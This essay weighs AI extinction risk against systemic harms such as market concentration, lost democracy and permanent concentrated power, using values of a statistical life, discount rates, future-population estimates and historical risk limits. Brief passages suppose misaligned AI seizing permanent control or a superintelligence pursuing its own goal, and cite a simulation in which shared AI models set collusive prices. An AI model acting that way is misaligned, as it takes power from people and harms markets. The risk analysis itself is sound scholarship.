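The market for AI models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly as it would if a market went from two equal firms to five. The price of a token, the small unit of text that AI developers charge for, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell much less regularly for the best models, and models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

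The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic but also highly contested. It counts eight developers whose models offer the best combination of quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier. A model typically keeps that position for only a few months. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

This competition may not last. *Concentrating Intelligence* points to large economies of scale in computing power, data and talent, which could tip the market towards a few firms. It also points to the danger that developers will control their suppliers and the businesses that build on their models. In the model of AI-using firms in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), industry concentration does not move steadily in one direction as AI spreads. The data on such firms are mixed so far. *Competition in the age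 of AI* (2026) found that firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, although sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated.

Concentration among AI developers could also raise prices in markets outside AI if competing firms let the same model set their prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested this in a simulated market of four firms, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When each firm used a model from a different developer, prices were significantly less collusive than in the average market where all four used the same model. Other mixtures gave no significant improvement. The simulation does not measure how often real firms delegate pricing in this way, so it can't provide a figure for S.

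Even if AI concentrates markets, the loss need not be large. Baqaee and Farhi found that US productivity rose as high-markup firms grew at the expense of others, because the high-markup firms had been too small. In Edmond and colleagues' model, taxing large firms lowers the average markup but worsens misallocation. An estimate of S that counted every gain in market share as a loss to society would be too high.

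### The income lost with democracy

The damage from a dominant firm can extend beyond prices to politics, because the firm can use its money and importance to influence the rules it has to follow. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* warns that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to decide how governments regulate them, and that one or two providers might control a significant part of the economy.

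Economists have measured how much bad government lowers income. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Countries tend to democratise after a slump, so comparing growth before and after could credit democracy with an ordinary recovery. The study therefore compared countries whose incomes had recently followed similar paths. As a check, it also used regional waves of democratisation to predict when a country would change, which leaves out changes driven by the country's own economy. With each method, income per head after 25 years was 20% to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. The Atlantic Council's *Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2025) put the gain at only 8.8% after twenty years.

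Suppose AI tips countries that produce a tenth of world output, $12 trillion a year, out of democracy at the start of the window. Losing a 20% gain leaves a country about 17% poorer. If that loss builds up evenly over 25 years, it averages 6.7% over the first twenty, or $0.8 trillion a year. S is then $16 trillion, and the cap is

16 / (16 + 83,000) ≈ 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,200.

This treats the collapse as certain. If it has a 10% chance of happening, the cap is a tenth as high.

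It also assumes that losing democracy lowers income by as much as gaining it raises income, and the direct evidence suggests a smaller loss. In *Democracy in Decline*, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025) found that countries whose democracies collapsed between 1999 and 2023 lost about 1.5% of income per head on average, and 4% to 6% after two decades. With a 1.5% loss, S in the worked example drops to $3.6 trillion and the cap to about 0.004%.

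One reason to expect such a difference is that democracies resemble one another in having elections and separated powers, while autocracies concentrate power in many different ways, some less damaging to the economy than others. Another is that much of the harm seems to come slowly, through cuts to education and social support. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt's estimate deserves more weight because it measures the event that matters here, but only collapses from the first few years of their data happened early enough to be followed for twenty years.

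### What income leaves out

Income is a poor measure of what people lose with their democracy. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt traced nearly all of the economic loss to the end of free and fair elections. Losing free expression or independent courts had little effect on income, even though it can seriously harm people, such as someone jailed for a joke about the president.

In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) separated hybrid regimes, which mix elections with manipulation and weak accountability, from full autocracies. They found that hybrid regimes had about 20% lower income per head than either democracies or full autocracies. Taken literally, this means that a country that slid from democracy into a hybrid regime would lose about a fifth of its income, then regain it by becoming a full autocracy. If S included only income, full autocracy, the worst political outcome,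 would therefore count as no loss.

Some people can also become worse off without average income falling. Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues (2025) studied US states where democratic institutions weakened between 2000 and 2023. Income per head did not systematically fall, but inequality and poverty rose, and businesses spent less on research and registered fewer patents.

Including these losses requires putting a dollar value on freedom itself. If people in the worked example would give up a tenth of their income to keep their democracy, apart from its effect on growth, S rises by $24 trillion and the cap rises from 0.019% to 0.048%. At $10 million per life, a repressive regime that killed a million people would add another $10 trillion, as much as the entire systemic loss in the reference case.

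The examples also cover only twenty years, and the loss of income is largest at the end of that period. The extinction loss includes all the years that people now alive would have gone on to live, so a fair comparison has to count lasting political harm over the same period.

### Power that never ends

The most serious possibility is that a government or company uses AI to take permanent control. People who study existential risk generally group this outcome with extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Permanent authoritarian rule could be a catastrophe of the second kind, even if nobody died.

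Let q be the probability that, if AI does not cause extinction, concentrated power becomes permanent within the window. Let k be the fraction of the extinction loss E that this would destroy. The expected loss from it is qkE, which has to be added to the other systemic harms. The condition for ranking systemic harms first becomes

pE ≤ (1 − p)(S + qkE),

and, as long as S and qkE are both small compared with E, the cap is roughly

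S/E + qk.

With q = 1% and k = 0.5, the added term is 0.5%, about forty times the reference cap, and the total is about 0.51%. A 1% chance of permanent tyranny therefore affects the cap far more than any plausible dispute about markups or wages.

Unlike S/E, the added term qk does not shrink when someone puts a higher value on the future. If E becomes a thousand times larger, S/E falls from 0.012% to 0.000012%, but qk stays at 0.5%. Permanent rule would damage the same future that extinction would remove, so valuing that future more increases both losses by the same factor. People who rank extinction first because so much is at stake have the same reason to worry about permanent tyranny.

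This holds only if the loss is permanent. If a regime halves the value of life for 200 years and then falls, in a future that would have lasted a million years, it destroys half of what people would have had in those two centuries but only 0.01% of the value of the whole future. With q still at 1%, the added term is 0.0001%.

The value of k is hard to judge even for people alive today. A loss of one half (k = 0.5) means the average person would be indifferent between living under the regime and taking a 50% risk of immediate death to live as before. Most people in today's autocracies would surely refuse that bet, so k = 0.5 describes something much worse than an ordinary dictatorship. If k were 0.05, the added term would be 0.05%, still about four times the reference cap. In principle, k could be greater than 1 if the regime made most lives worse than no life at all.

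History gives little reason to expect concentrated power to be permanent. Autocracies can end when rulers die, allies turn on them, or armies refuse to fire on crowds. Campos and colleagues report that autocracies have lasted about 17 years on average since 1960. At that average, an autocracy with the same chance of ending every year would have about 1 chance in 130,000 of lasting two centuries. Some of the regimes in their data were still in power when the data ended, so the true average is longer.

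However, AI could remove these weaknesses. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order. A ruler whose machines did this work would need far less cooperation, and cheap surveillance could expose a conspiracy before it had many members. A regime that controlled the whole world also could not lose a war to a freer neighbour. These are good reasons not to apply the old average to a heavily automated state, but they do not establish that q is as high as 1%, because the regime would also have to keep its leaders from quarrelling and its machines under control for ever.

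The catastrophic side has a matching term, because misaligned AI systems might take control permanently and leave people alive. If this has probability r and destroys the same fraction k, the cap becomes roughly S/E + qk − rk. The qk term therefore helps the ranking only to the extent that permanent rule by people with AI is more likely than permanent rule by AI. If the two are equally likely, the cap returns to S/E.

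### Catastrophe by accumulation

Systemic harms might also end in collapse without anyone seizing power. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a change that may be impossible to undo.

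The mechanism depends on how the harms interact. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda weaken trust in elections and the press. Surveillance leads people to censor themselves, which weakens public debate further, and opaque financial products make economies easier to destabilise. Kasirzadeh imagines these developments in 2035, when household devices, power grids and markets all rely on AI. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, and societies already weakened in other ways have trouble recovering.

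The hypothesis explains how harms that look minor one by one could do far more damage together. Adding up separate estimates for bias, lost jobs and markups, as S does, would miss damage that appears only when the harms interact. But the scenario illustrates how this could happen and includes no estimate of its probability. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, and notes that researchers still need to test how the feedback loops behave. A collapse of government and trade would also be far from human extinction, and societies have rebuilt after wars, plagues and famines.

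Extinction caused by accumulated harms would normally count in p. But p can instead cover only decisive extinction, with accumulative extinction going into the added term with k = 1. If the accumulative route has a probability of 0.2%, the cap on decisive extinction is about 0.21%, and the total probability of extinction can be as high as 0.41%. Someone can therefore rank systemic harms first for this reason without thinking extinction very unlikely, as long as they think it would probably come about through systemic harms.

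In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the change of focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". They also consider systemic risks "unlikely to be existential", so they can't use a large qk to defend their ranking. Their cap has to come from ordinary losses, which so far have given values well below 1%.

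The cap depends heavily on what probability "unlikely" stands for. With k = 0.5, the added term is smaller than the reference cap only if q is below about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,150. Many people would call a 1% chance unlikely, and a q of 1% would raise the cap to 0.51%. But a defender who relied on that 1% would be ranking systemic harms first because they might be existential, which is not the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

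They also argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, through licences or bans on openly released models, would reduce competition and create single points of failure. Such a policy could lower p while raising q. If a licensing system cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raised the probability of permanent tyranny by 0.3 points, it would increase expected loss if k = 0.5 and reduce it if k = 0.2.

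## The cap when only people now alive count

The caps for bias, job loss and concentrated power all use the same extinction loss, $83,000 trillion, which comes from valuing each of 8.3 billion deaths at $10 million. Economists have other ways to value the same deaths. With S held at $10 trillion, the choice among them changes the cap by a factor of about 200:

| Way of valuing extinction | Extinction loss | Cap |
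|---|---|---|
| US value, $10 million per death | $83,000 trillion | 0.012% |
| Value adjusted to world incomes, $1.3 million per death | $10,800 trillion | 0.09% |
| Lost output, net discount rate of 1% | $12,000 trillion | 0.08% |
| Lost output, net discount rate of 2% | $6,000 trillion | 0.17% |
| Lost output, net discount rate of 5% | $2,400 trillion | 0.41% |
| Years of life, with no money involved | 332 billion life-years | 0.03% |
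| Posner's low value, $50,000 per death | $415 trillion | 2.4% |

The life-year row uses a systemic loss of 100 million life-years in place of the $10 trillion.

### What Americans pay for small risks

The $10 million figure comes mostly from the labour market. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, uses the example of workers who earn extra pay for facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, put US estimates at around $10 million in 2017 dollars.

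Official values have since gone up because prices and real incomes have risen. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012 and, in its latest update, $14.2 million for 2025. At $14.2 million per death, the extinction loss is about $118,000 trillion and the cap is 0.0085%, or 1 in 11,800.

At the reference cap, each person's risk of dying is 1 in 8,300 over twenty years. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 in Sunstein's example, so the reference case at least applies the VSL to a risk of roughly the size economists have studied.

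### Values that follow income

Most people are much poorer than Americans and could pay far less for safety. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated average VSLs of $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries.

About a sixth of the world's people live in high-income countries, more than a third in each of the two middle groups, and under a tenth in low-income countries. Weighting the four averages by population gives about $1.7 million per death and a cap of 0.07%. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* uses the same method for its global figure. The true average could easily be lower. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost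 Analysis* (2019) that economists know less about the values held by poorer populations, and Viscusi and Masterman found that the VSL responds more strongly to income among them. The table therefore uses $1.3 million, a little above the average for upper-middle-income countries.

Many people find adjusting the VSL for income repugnant, since it counts a death in a high-income country as much as sixty deaths in a low-income one. An income-adjusted VSL reflects how much money people have as well as how much they want to live. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* uses a single US value, $11.5 million in 2024 dollars, for every country on grounds of equity, with income-adjusted values as alternatives.

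Anyone who adjusts the value of lives for income has to adjust systemic losses the same way, because a dollar matters more to a poor person whether she spends it on safety or loses it to a biased lender.

Suppose, as before, that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, and that a dollar counts as one dollar for someone on the world's average income. If the VSL is proportional to income, the two adjustments cancel for deaths, so every life counts equally, at the average of $1.3 million, and E doesn't change. But S now depends on who bears the $10 trillion. If it falls on people with half the average income, it counts as $20 trillion and the cap rises to 0.19%. If it falls on people with twice the average, it counts as $5 trillion and the cap drops to 0.05%.

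Farrow (2021) uses a milder rule for the United States, which multiplies losses to the poorest fifth by 2.1 and losses to the richest fifth by 0.5. Under this rule, a dollar lost by someone in the poorest fifth still counts about four times as much as a dollar lost by someone in the richest fifth.

### Lost output

Another approach counts the output the economy would lose instead of what people would pay. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If it would otherwise grow forever at a steady rate, its present value is one year's output divided by the net rate, which is the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 3%, the net rate is 1% and the loss is $12,000 trillion. A net rate of 5% reduces the loss to $2,400 trillion, which raises the cap from 0.08% to 0.41%.

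This formula implicitly counts future generations, because people not yet born would produce most of the output in later centuries. Counting only the roughly forty years that people now alive have left raises the caps to 0.25%, 0.30% and 0.48%. The change is largest at the 1% discount rate, since a 5% rate already gives distant decades very little weight.

Output is a poor measure of what people lose when they die. It puts no value on the life of someone who has retired, or on anyone's time with friends. Average output is about $14,500 per person a year, so forty years of it comes to $580,000 before discounting, less than half the income-adjusted VSL. If AI caused extinction and machines kept the factories running, output might not fall at all.

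S would also have to count only lost output. Transfers from workers to employers don't change output, so S would leave out much of the harm from job loss and inequality. The higher caps in the output rows therefore depend on comparing a broad measure of systemic harm with a narrow measure of extinction.

### Years of life

Measuring harm in life-years avoids having to put a price on a life or choose whose income to use. A year of life counts the same for a farmer in Bihar as for a banker in London. The table repeats the 0.03% cap for displacement, in which 100 million workers each lose a year of life.

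Plain life-years count only early deaths, but most systemic harms make lives worse without ending them, so a fair comparison has to convert bad years into lost ones. Suppose each displaced worker also spends ten years a fifth worse off than before. That is equivalent to losing two more years, which brings the total to 300 million life-years and the cap to 0.09%. The one-fifth figure is invented, but leaving it out would amount to assuming that displaced workers are no worse off during those years.

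### Posner's $50,000

The 2.4% cap in the table comes from Posner's *Catastrophe*, which valued each death in an extinction at only $50,000. According to *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone's (2005) review of the book, Posner accepted that estimates of the value of a statistical life ran from $4 million to $9 million, averaging $7 million. But he thought them misleading for extinction because they came from rich countries and from risks larger than the chance of most catastrophes.

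The price people demand per unit of risk rises as risks become large. Someone who wants $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million. Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 167 times as dangerous, but hardly anyone would play it for 167 times as much money, about $1.17 million. Posner argued that the price must also fall as risks become very small, since people happily accept tiny risks for trivial benefits.

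With 6 billion people alive at the time, $50,000 each came to $300 trillion. Posner doubled this to $600 trillion as a crude allowance for future generations. Without the doubling, the total for today's population is $415 trillion.

Posner chose the low value partly to be conservative, since a precaution that is worth its cost at a low value of life is also worth it at a higher one. This suits an argument for spending more on catastrophes. It has the opposite effect on the cap, because a low value of life makes a high probability of extinction look compatible with ranking something else first.

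Posner also never meant the figure for a risk as high as 2.4%. Parson explains that Posner applied the hundredfold cut only to probabilities below 1 in a million. A 2.4% risk over twenty years is about 1 in 850 a year, more than a thousand times that threshold. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly probability of about 1 in 250,000, Posner used $2 million per life. For the bioterrorist plague in Reason's account of the talk, he used $7 million. Using $2 million lowers the cap to 0.06%, and using $7 million lowers it to 0.017%.

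Parson rejects the cut even for tiny risks. Studies of people's choices don't cover risks below 1 in a million because the sums would be a few dollars at most, so the lack of data isn't evidence that the VSL falls. People do ignore many small risks, but they overestimate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and extinction is surely all three. The analogy with Russian roulette also fails. In consistent models of choice, the price per unit of risk does rise for large risks, but it is nearly constant for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000.

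Stone suggests that if everyone died at once and without warning, there would arguably be no loss, because nobody would be left to suffer it. But the VSL doesn't depend on survivors, because it measures what people would give up beforehand to make their own deaths less likely.

### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of the living

People who worry about extinction often appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future. This is the best-known argument of longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well deserves special concern. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They also object that the longtermist argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk,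 which voters would never accept.

Their own argument uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. They estimate that this is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

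They propose precautions including better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They project that these precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

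Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think the precautions would actually cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

As a check, they also price each year of healthy life at $100,000 and get a benefit of $412 billion, just enough to justify the spending. At that price, the extinction loss for all 332 billion life-years is $33,200 trillion and the cap is 0.03%.

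The least certain premise is that the precautions would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that match our evidence about our own and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the number more vividly but doesn't give a reason to believe it. On their cautious assumptions, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points, which leaves little room for error. With their preferred value of life and discount rate, 0.025 points would be enough.

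AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise for the plan. Much of the rest would protect against pandemics, and they argue that even a pandemic no worse than COVID-19 would justify that part. So they don't evaluate the AI spending separately, or compare catastrophes with systemic harms. But their calculation does remove one possible defence of the ranking, that fear of catastrophe makes sense only to people with unusual views about people not yet born.

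The precautions would change each American's risk by only about 0.055 percentage points over the decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, at a cost of about $1,200 per person. Many of the risks in the wage studies are larger. A common objection to such calculations, that economists built the VSL for small risks to individuals, is much stronger against pricing the removal of a 10% risk, where a VSL of $10 million would imply that everyone would pay $1 million.

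Models that do not multiply a fixed value of a statistical life by a large risk can still support heavy spending. The Australian Treasury's 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* describes the economist Charles Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. In the main version with purely selfish people, spending more than 8% a year is worthwhile.

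### The collider and the end of the Earth

Physicists faced the question of an acceptable extinction risk in 1999 and 2000, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that collisions between gold nuclei might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of an exotic form of matter that would convert everything it touched. This could happen only if the exotic matter were stable, some of it carried a negative charge, and the collider could make the negatively charged kind. The speck would then have to survive slowing down, fuse with ordinary nuclei, and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

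Two groups also looked for evidence that did not rest entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have produced similar collisions in space for billions of years, yet the Moon is still here and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. A group associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the evidence from stars to conclude that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Brookhaven's group used the Moon and got limits from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

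In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2000) objected that these limits were not small enough to be reassuring by themselves. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. The weakest of Brookhaven's limits allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that a risk-averse society should consider a risk of 120 expected deaths at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill that many people, whatever its scientific value, and Kent guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths.

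These numbers are upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may be zero, as Kent made clear. Kent objected to calling the limits sufficient, and some of the groups' statements were plainly wrong. The CERN group wrote that its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the limit of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one. The Brookhaven group first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it removed such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

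Kent then looked for an official standard and found one in British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million per year. The rule protected the people most at risk, typically between a few and a few hundred, and the events it covered would often kill fewer than ten. Kent took five deaths as typical. The tolerated toll is then 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and spreading it over the whole population gives

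5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year,

or one chance in a million billion. This counts nobody's descendants, and Kent argued that including them would make the limit far stricter still.

The derivation is weak where Kent turns the board's rule into a limit on total deaths. The rule limits the risk to each exposed person, and the limit is the same whether the group has five members or three hundred. If the rule is about individuals, an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year would satisfy it, because each person would face that risk. Over twenty years this comes to 0.002%, about a sixth of the reference cap. Kent's 120-death argument does not depend on the radiation rule, so this problem does not affect it.

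Kent also considered the objection that the limit ignores the benefits of research, and partly conceded it. The collider might lead to discoveries that save lives, which could justify a risk above 10⁻¹⁵. But that would make the risk worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible.

### Why the limits differ so much

Over twenty years, Kent's limit comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly six billion times smaller than the reference cap. Most of the difference arises because Kent asked what risk society should tolerate, judging by what it already gives up to avert a death, while the cap depends only on whether one expected loss is larger than another.

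At the reference cap, AI would cause a million expected deaths over twenty years, or 50,000 a year. This can still rank second because the systemic loss of $10 trillion is also equivalent to a million deaths, at $10 million per death. If the systemic loss were only $10 million, the value of one death, the cap would be 1 in 8.3 billion, close to Kent's condition that a negligible risk must cause far less than one expected death. Because the cap rises with the systemic loss while Kent's limit is fixed, a risk can be below the cap and still be far too high to accept.

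Putting a higher dollar value on each death wouldn't remove the difference. According to Stone, Posner observed that US regulations imply values from $100,000 per death, for unvented space heaters, to $92 billion, for two herbicides in drinking water. The lowest value would put the cap at 1.2%. The highest would put it at about 1 in 76 million, which is still more than half a million times Kent's limit.

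Kent discussed a similar comparison called "dominant risk", in which a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than dangers we already face. Some of the people involved in the collider decision considered an "asteroid test", which would have allowed an artificial extinction risk of up to about 1 in a billion per year, roughly the natural risk from large asteroids. Kent was unpersuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. A policy that ignored extinction because it ranked second to systemic harms would rely on the same excuse, though the ranking alone does not.

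An earlier limit did come from weighing extinction against a rival harm. During the Second World War, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a physicist and a leader of the American bomb project, decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which draws on a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure from the same article as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Compton was weighing this risk against that of a German bomb, and Buck quoted him as saying that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

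About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed tens of millions. If Compton was comparing expected deaths, he valued getting the bomb first at only about 7,000 lives, which is hard to believe of someone who feared a Nazi victory. He may have thought extinction much worse than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or he may not have calculated anything. The Los Alamos laboratory's report on the danger contains no probability, and when Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

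## The cap when future generations count

The philosopher David Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second war is about 1% worse than the first, because 83 million more people die. Parfit thought the second war was many times worse, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed.

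Adding the lives of future generations to E, the extinction loss, lowers the cap on the extinction probability. Depending on the assumptions, the cap falls only slightly or to below one in a trillion trillion.

### Estimates of the future population

In 2013 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, described a scenario he considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reconstructs the sum: with lifespans of a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. At $10 million each, losing them costs $10²³. With S still at $10 trillion, or $10¹³, the cap is

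10¹³ / (10¹³ + 10²³) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

This is more than a million times lower than the reference cap. People now alive make up less than a millionth of the loss.

Much larger estimates exist. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists figures for a humanity that stays on Earth, spreads through the solar system or settles the Milky Way. The highest figure assumes digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers and could live where people can't.

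| Scenario | Future lives | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Current fertility trends continue | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 38,000 |
| Earth, for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million |
| Earth, for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10⁻²¹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻³⁹ |

The top row comes from demographic projections of how many people will be born. Thorstad objects that the other figures instead describe how many people a region could hold. Women worldwide had an average of more than five children each in 1965 and about 2.3 by the early 2020s. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even 30 billion births would leave the cap at 0.0026%, about a fifth of the reference cap.

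Fertility could recover if groups that have many children make up a growing share of humanity, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, because fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

Greaves and MacAskill use large numbers for a different reason. Expected loss depends on the average over all possible futures, and a few enormous futures can dominate that average. Someone might be 99% sure of the demographic projection and give Bostrom's scenario a 1% chance. The expected number of future lives is then 10¹⁴, and the cap is 1 in 100 million. The projection has almost no effect on this cap, even though the person is almost certain it is right.

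### A constant risk of extinction

For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk of extinction has to stay below about 2 in a million per century. People who worry about extinction usually think the present risk is far higher. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6.

*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, which Thorstad credits to Ord, to work out what such a risk does to the value of the future. Let r be the probability of extinction from any cause in each century, and let v be the value of one century of human life. If humanity gets through this century, it has v for certain, a 1 − r chance of another v in the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of a third, and so on. Extinction this century therefore loses

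L = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …

The terms after the first sum to (1 − r)L, so L = v + (1 − r)L, which gives L = v/r.

At r = 1/6, the loss is six centuries' worth, and the cap is only a sixth of what it would be if one century counted. If the $83,000 trillion in the reference case stands for the first century, the cap falls from 0.012% to 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. (A full century of 8.3 billion people actually contains about 2.5 times as many life-years as people now alive have left, so strictly this cap and the others built on v should be 2.5 times lower.)

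The model assumes that every century is equally good. If value instead grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the loss is v/r², or 36 centuries' worth. If value grows with the square of time, the loss is 396 centuries' worth and the cap falls to 1 in 3.3 million.

Risk also greatly reduces the population estimates. At a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad finds that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives shrink to an expected 4 billion, about half the number of people alive today. The Milky Way figure shrinks from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵. That still gives an extremely low cap, but only because of the generous assumption that people fill the galaxy from the first century.

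A high r supports the ranking only if most of the risk comes from something other than AI. With a loss of v/r, the ranking requires roughly p × v/r ≤ S, or p/r ≤ S/v, which in the reference case limits p to 0.012% of r. Ord's 1 in 6 includes about 1 in 10 for AI, or roughly 2% over twenty years, which is a thousand times the cap of 0.002%. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless should subtract AI's share from r, which leaves about 1 in 15. The loss then rises to fifteen centuries' worth, and the cap falls to 0.0008%.

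If AI were the only danger, and equally dangerous in every century, no probability above zero would satisfy the condition. Over twenty years p would be about a fifth of r, however small r was. A lower risk would make extinction less likely but lengthen the expected future by the same factor.

### Why pessimism can weaken the case for prevention

It seems obvious that preventing extinction matters more if extinction is more likely. *High risk, low reward* argues that this is often wrong. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises humanity's chance of getting through the century by f × r, and getting through is worth v/r. The action is therefore worth

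fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, as is halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human life, because the next century carries the same risk.

A higher estimate of the risk lowers the value of reducing it more if the reduction is measured in percentage points. A cut of one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, a claim many people combine with very high estimates of the risk.

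The argument succeeds against that claim if the risk is constant. It supports the ranking much less, because v is still $83,000 trillion. Removing one ten-thousandth of this century's extinction risk would be worth $8.3 trillion, almost as much as the entire systemic loss in the reference case.

### The time of perils

Pessimists can reply that the danger is temporary. On this view, new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. If people survive the next few centuries, the view holds, the risk will fall and stay low.

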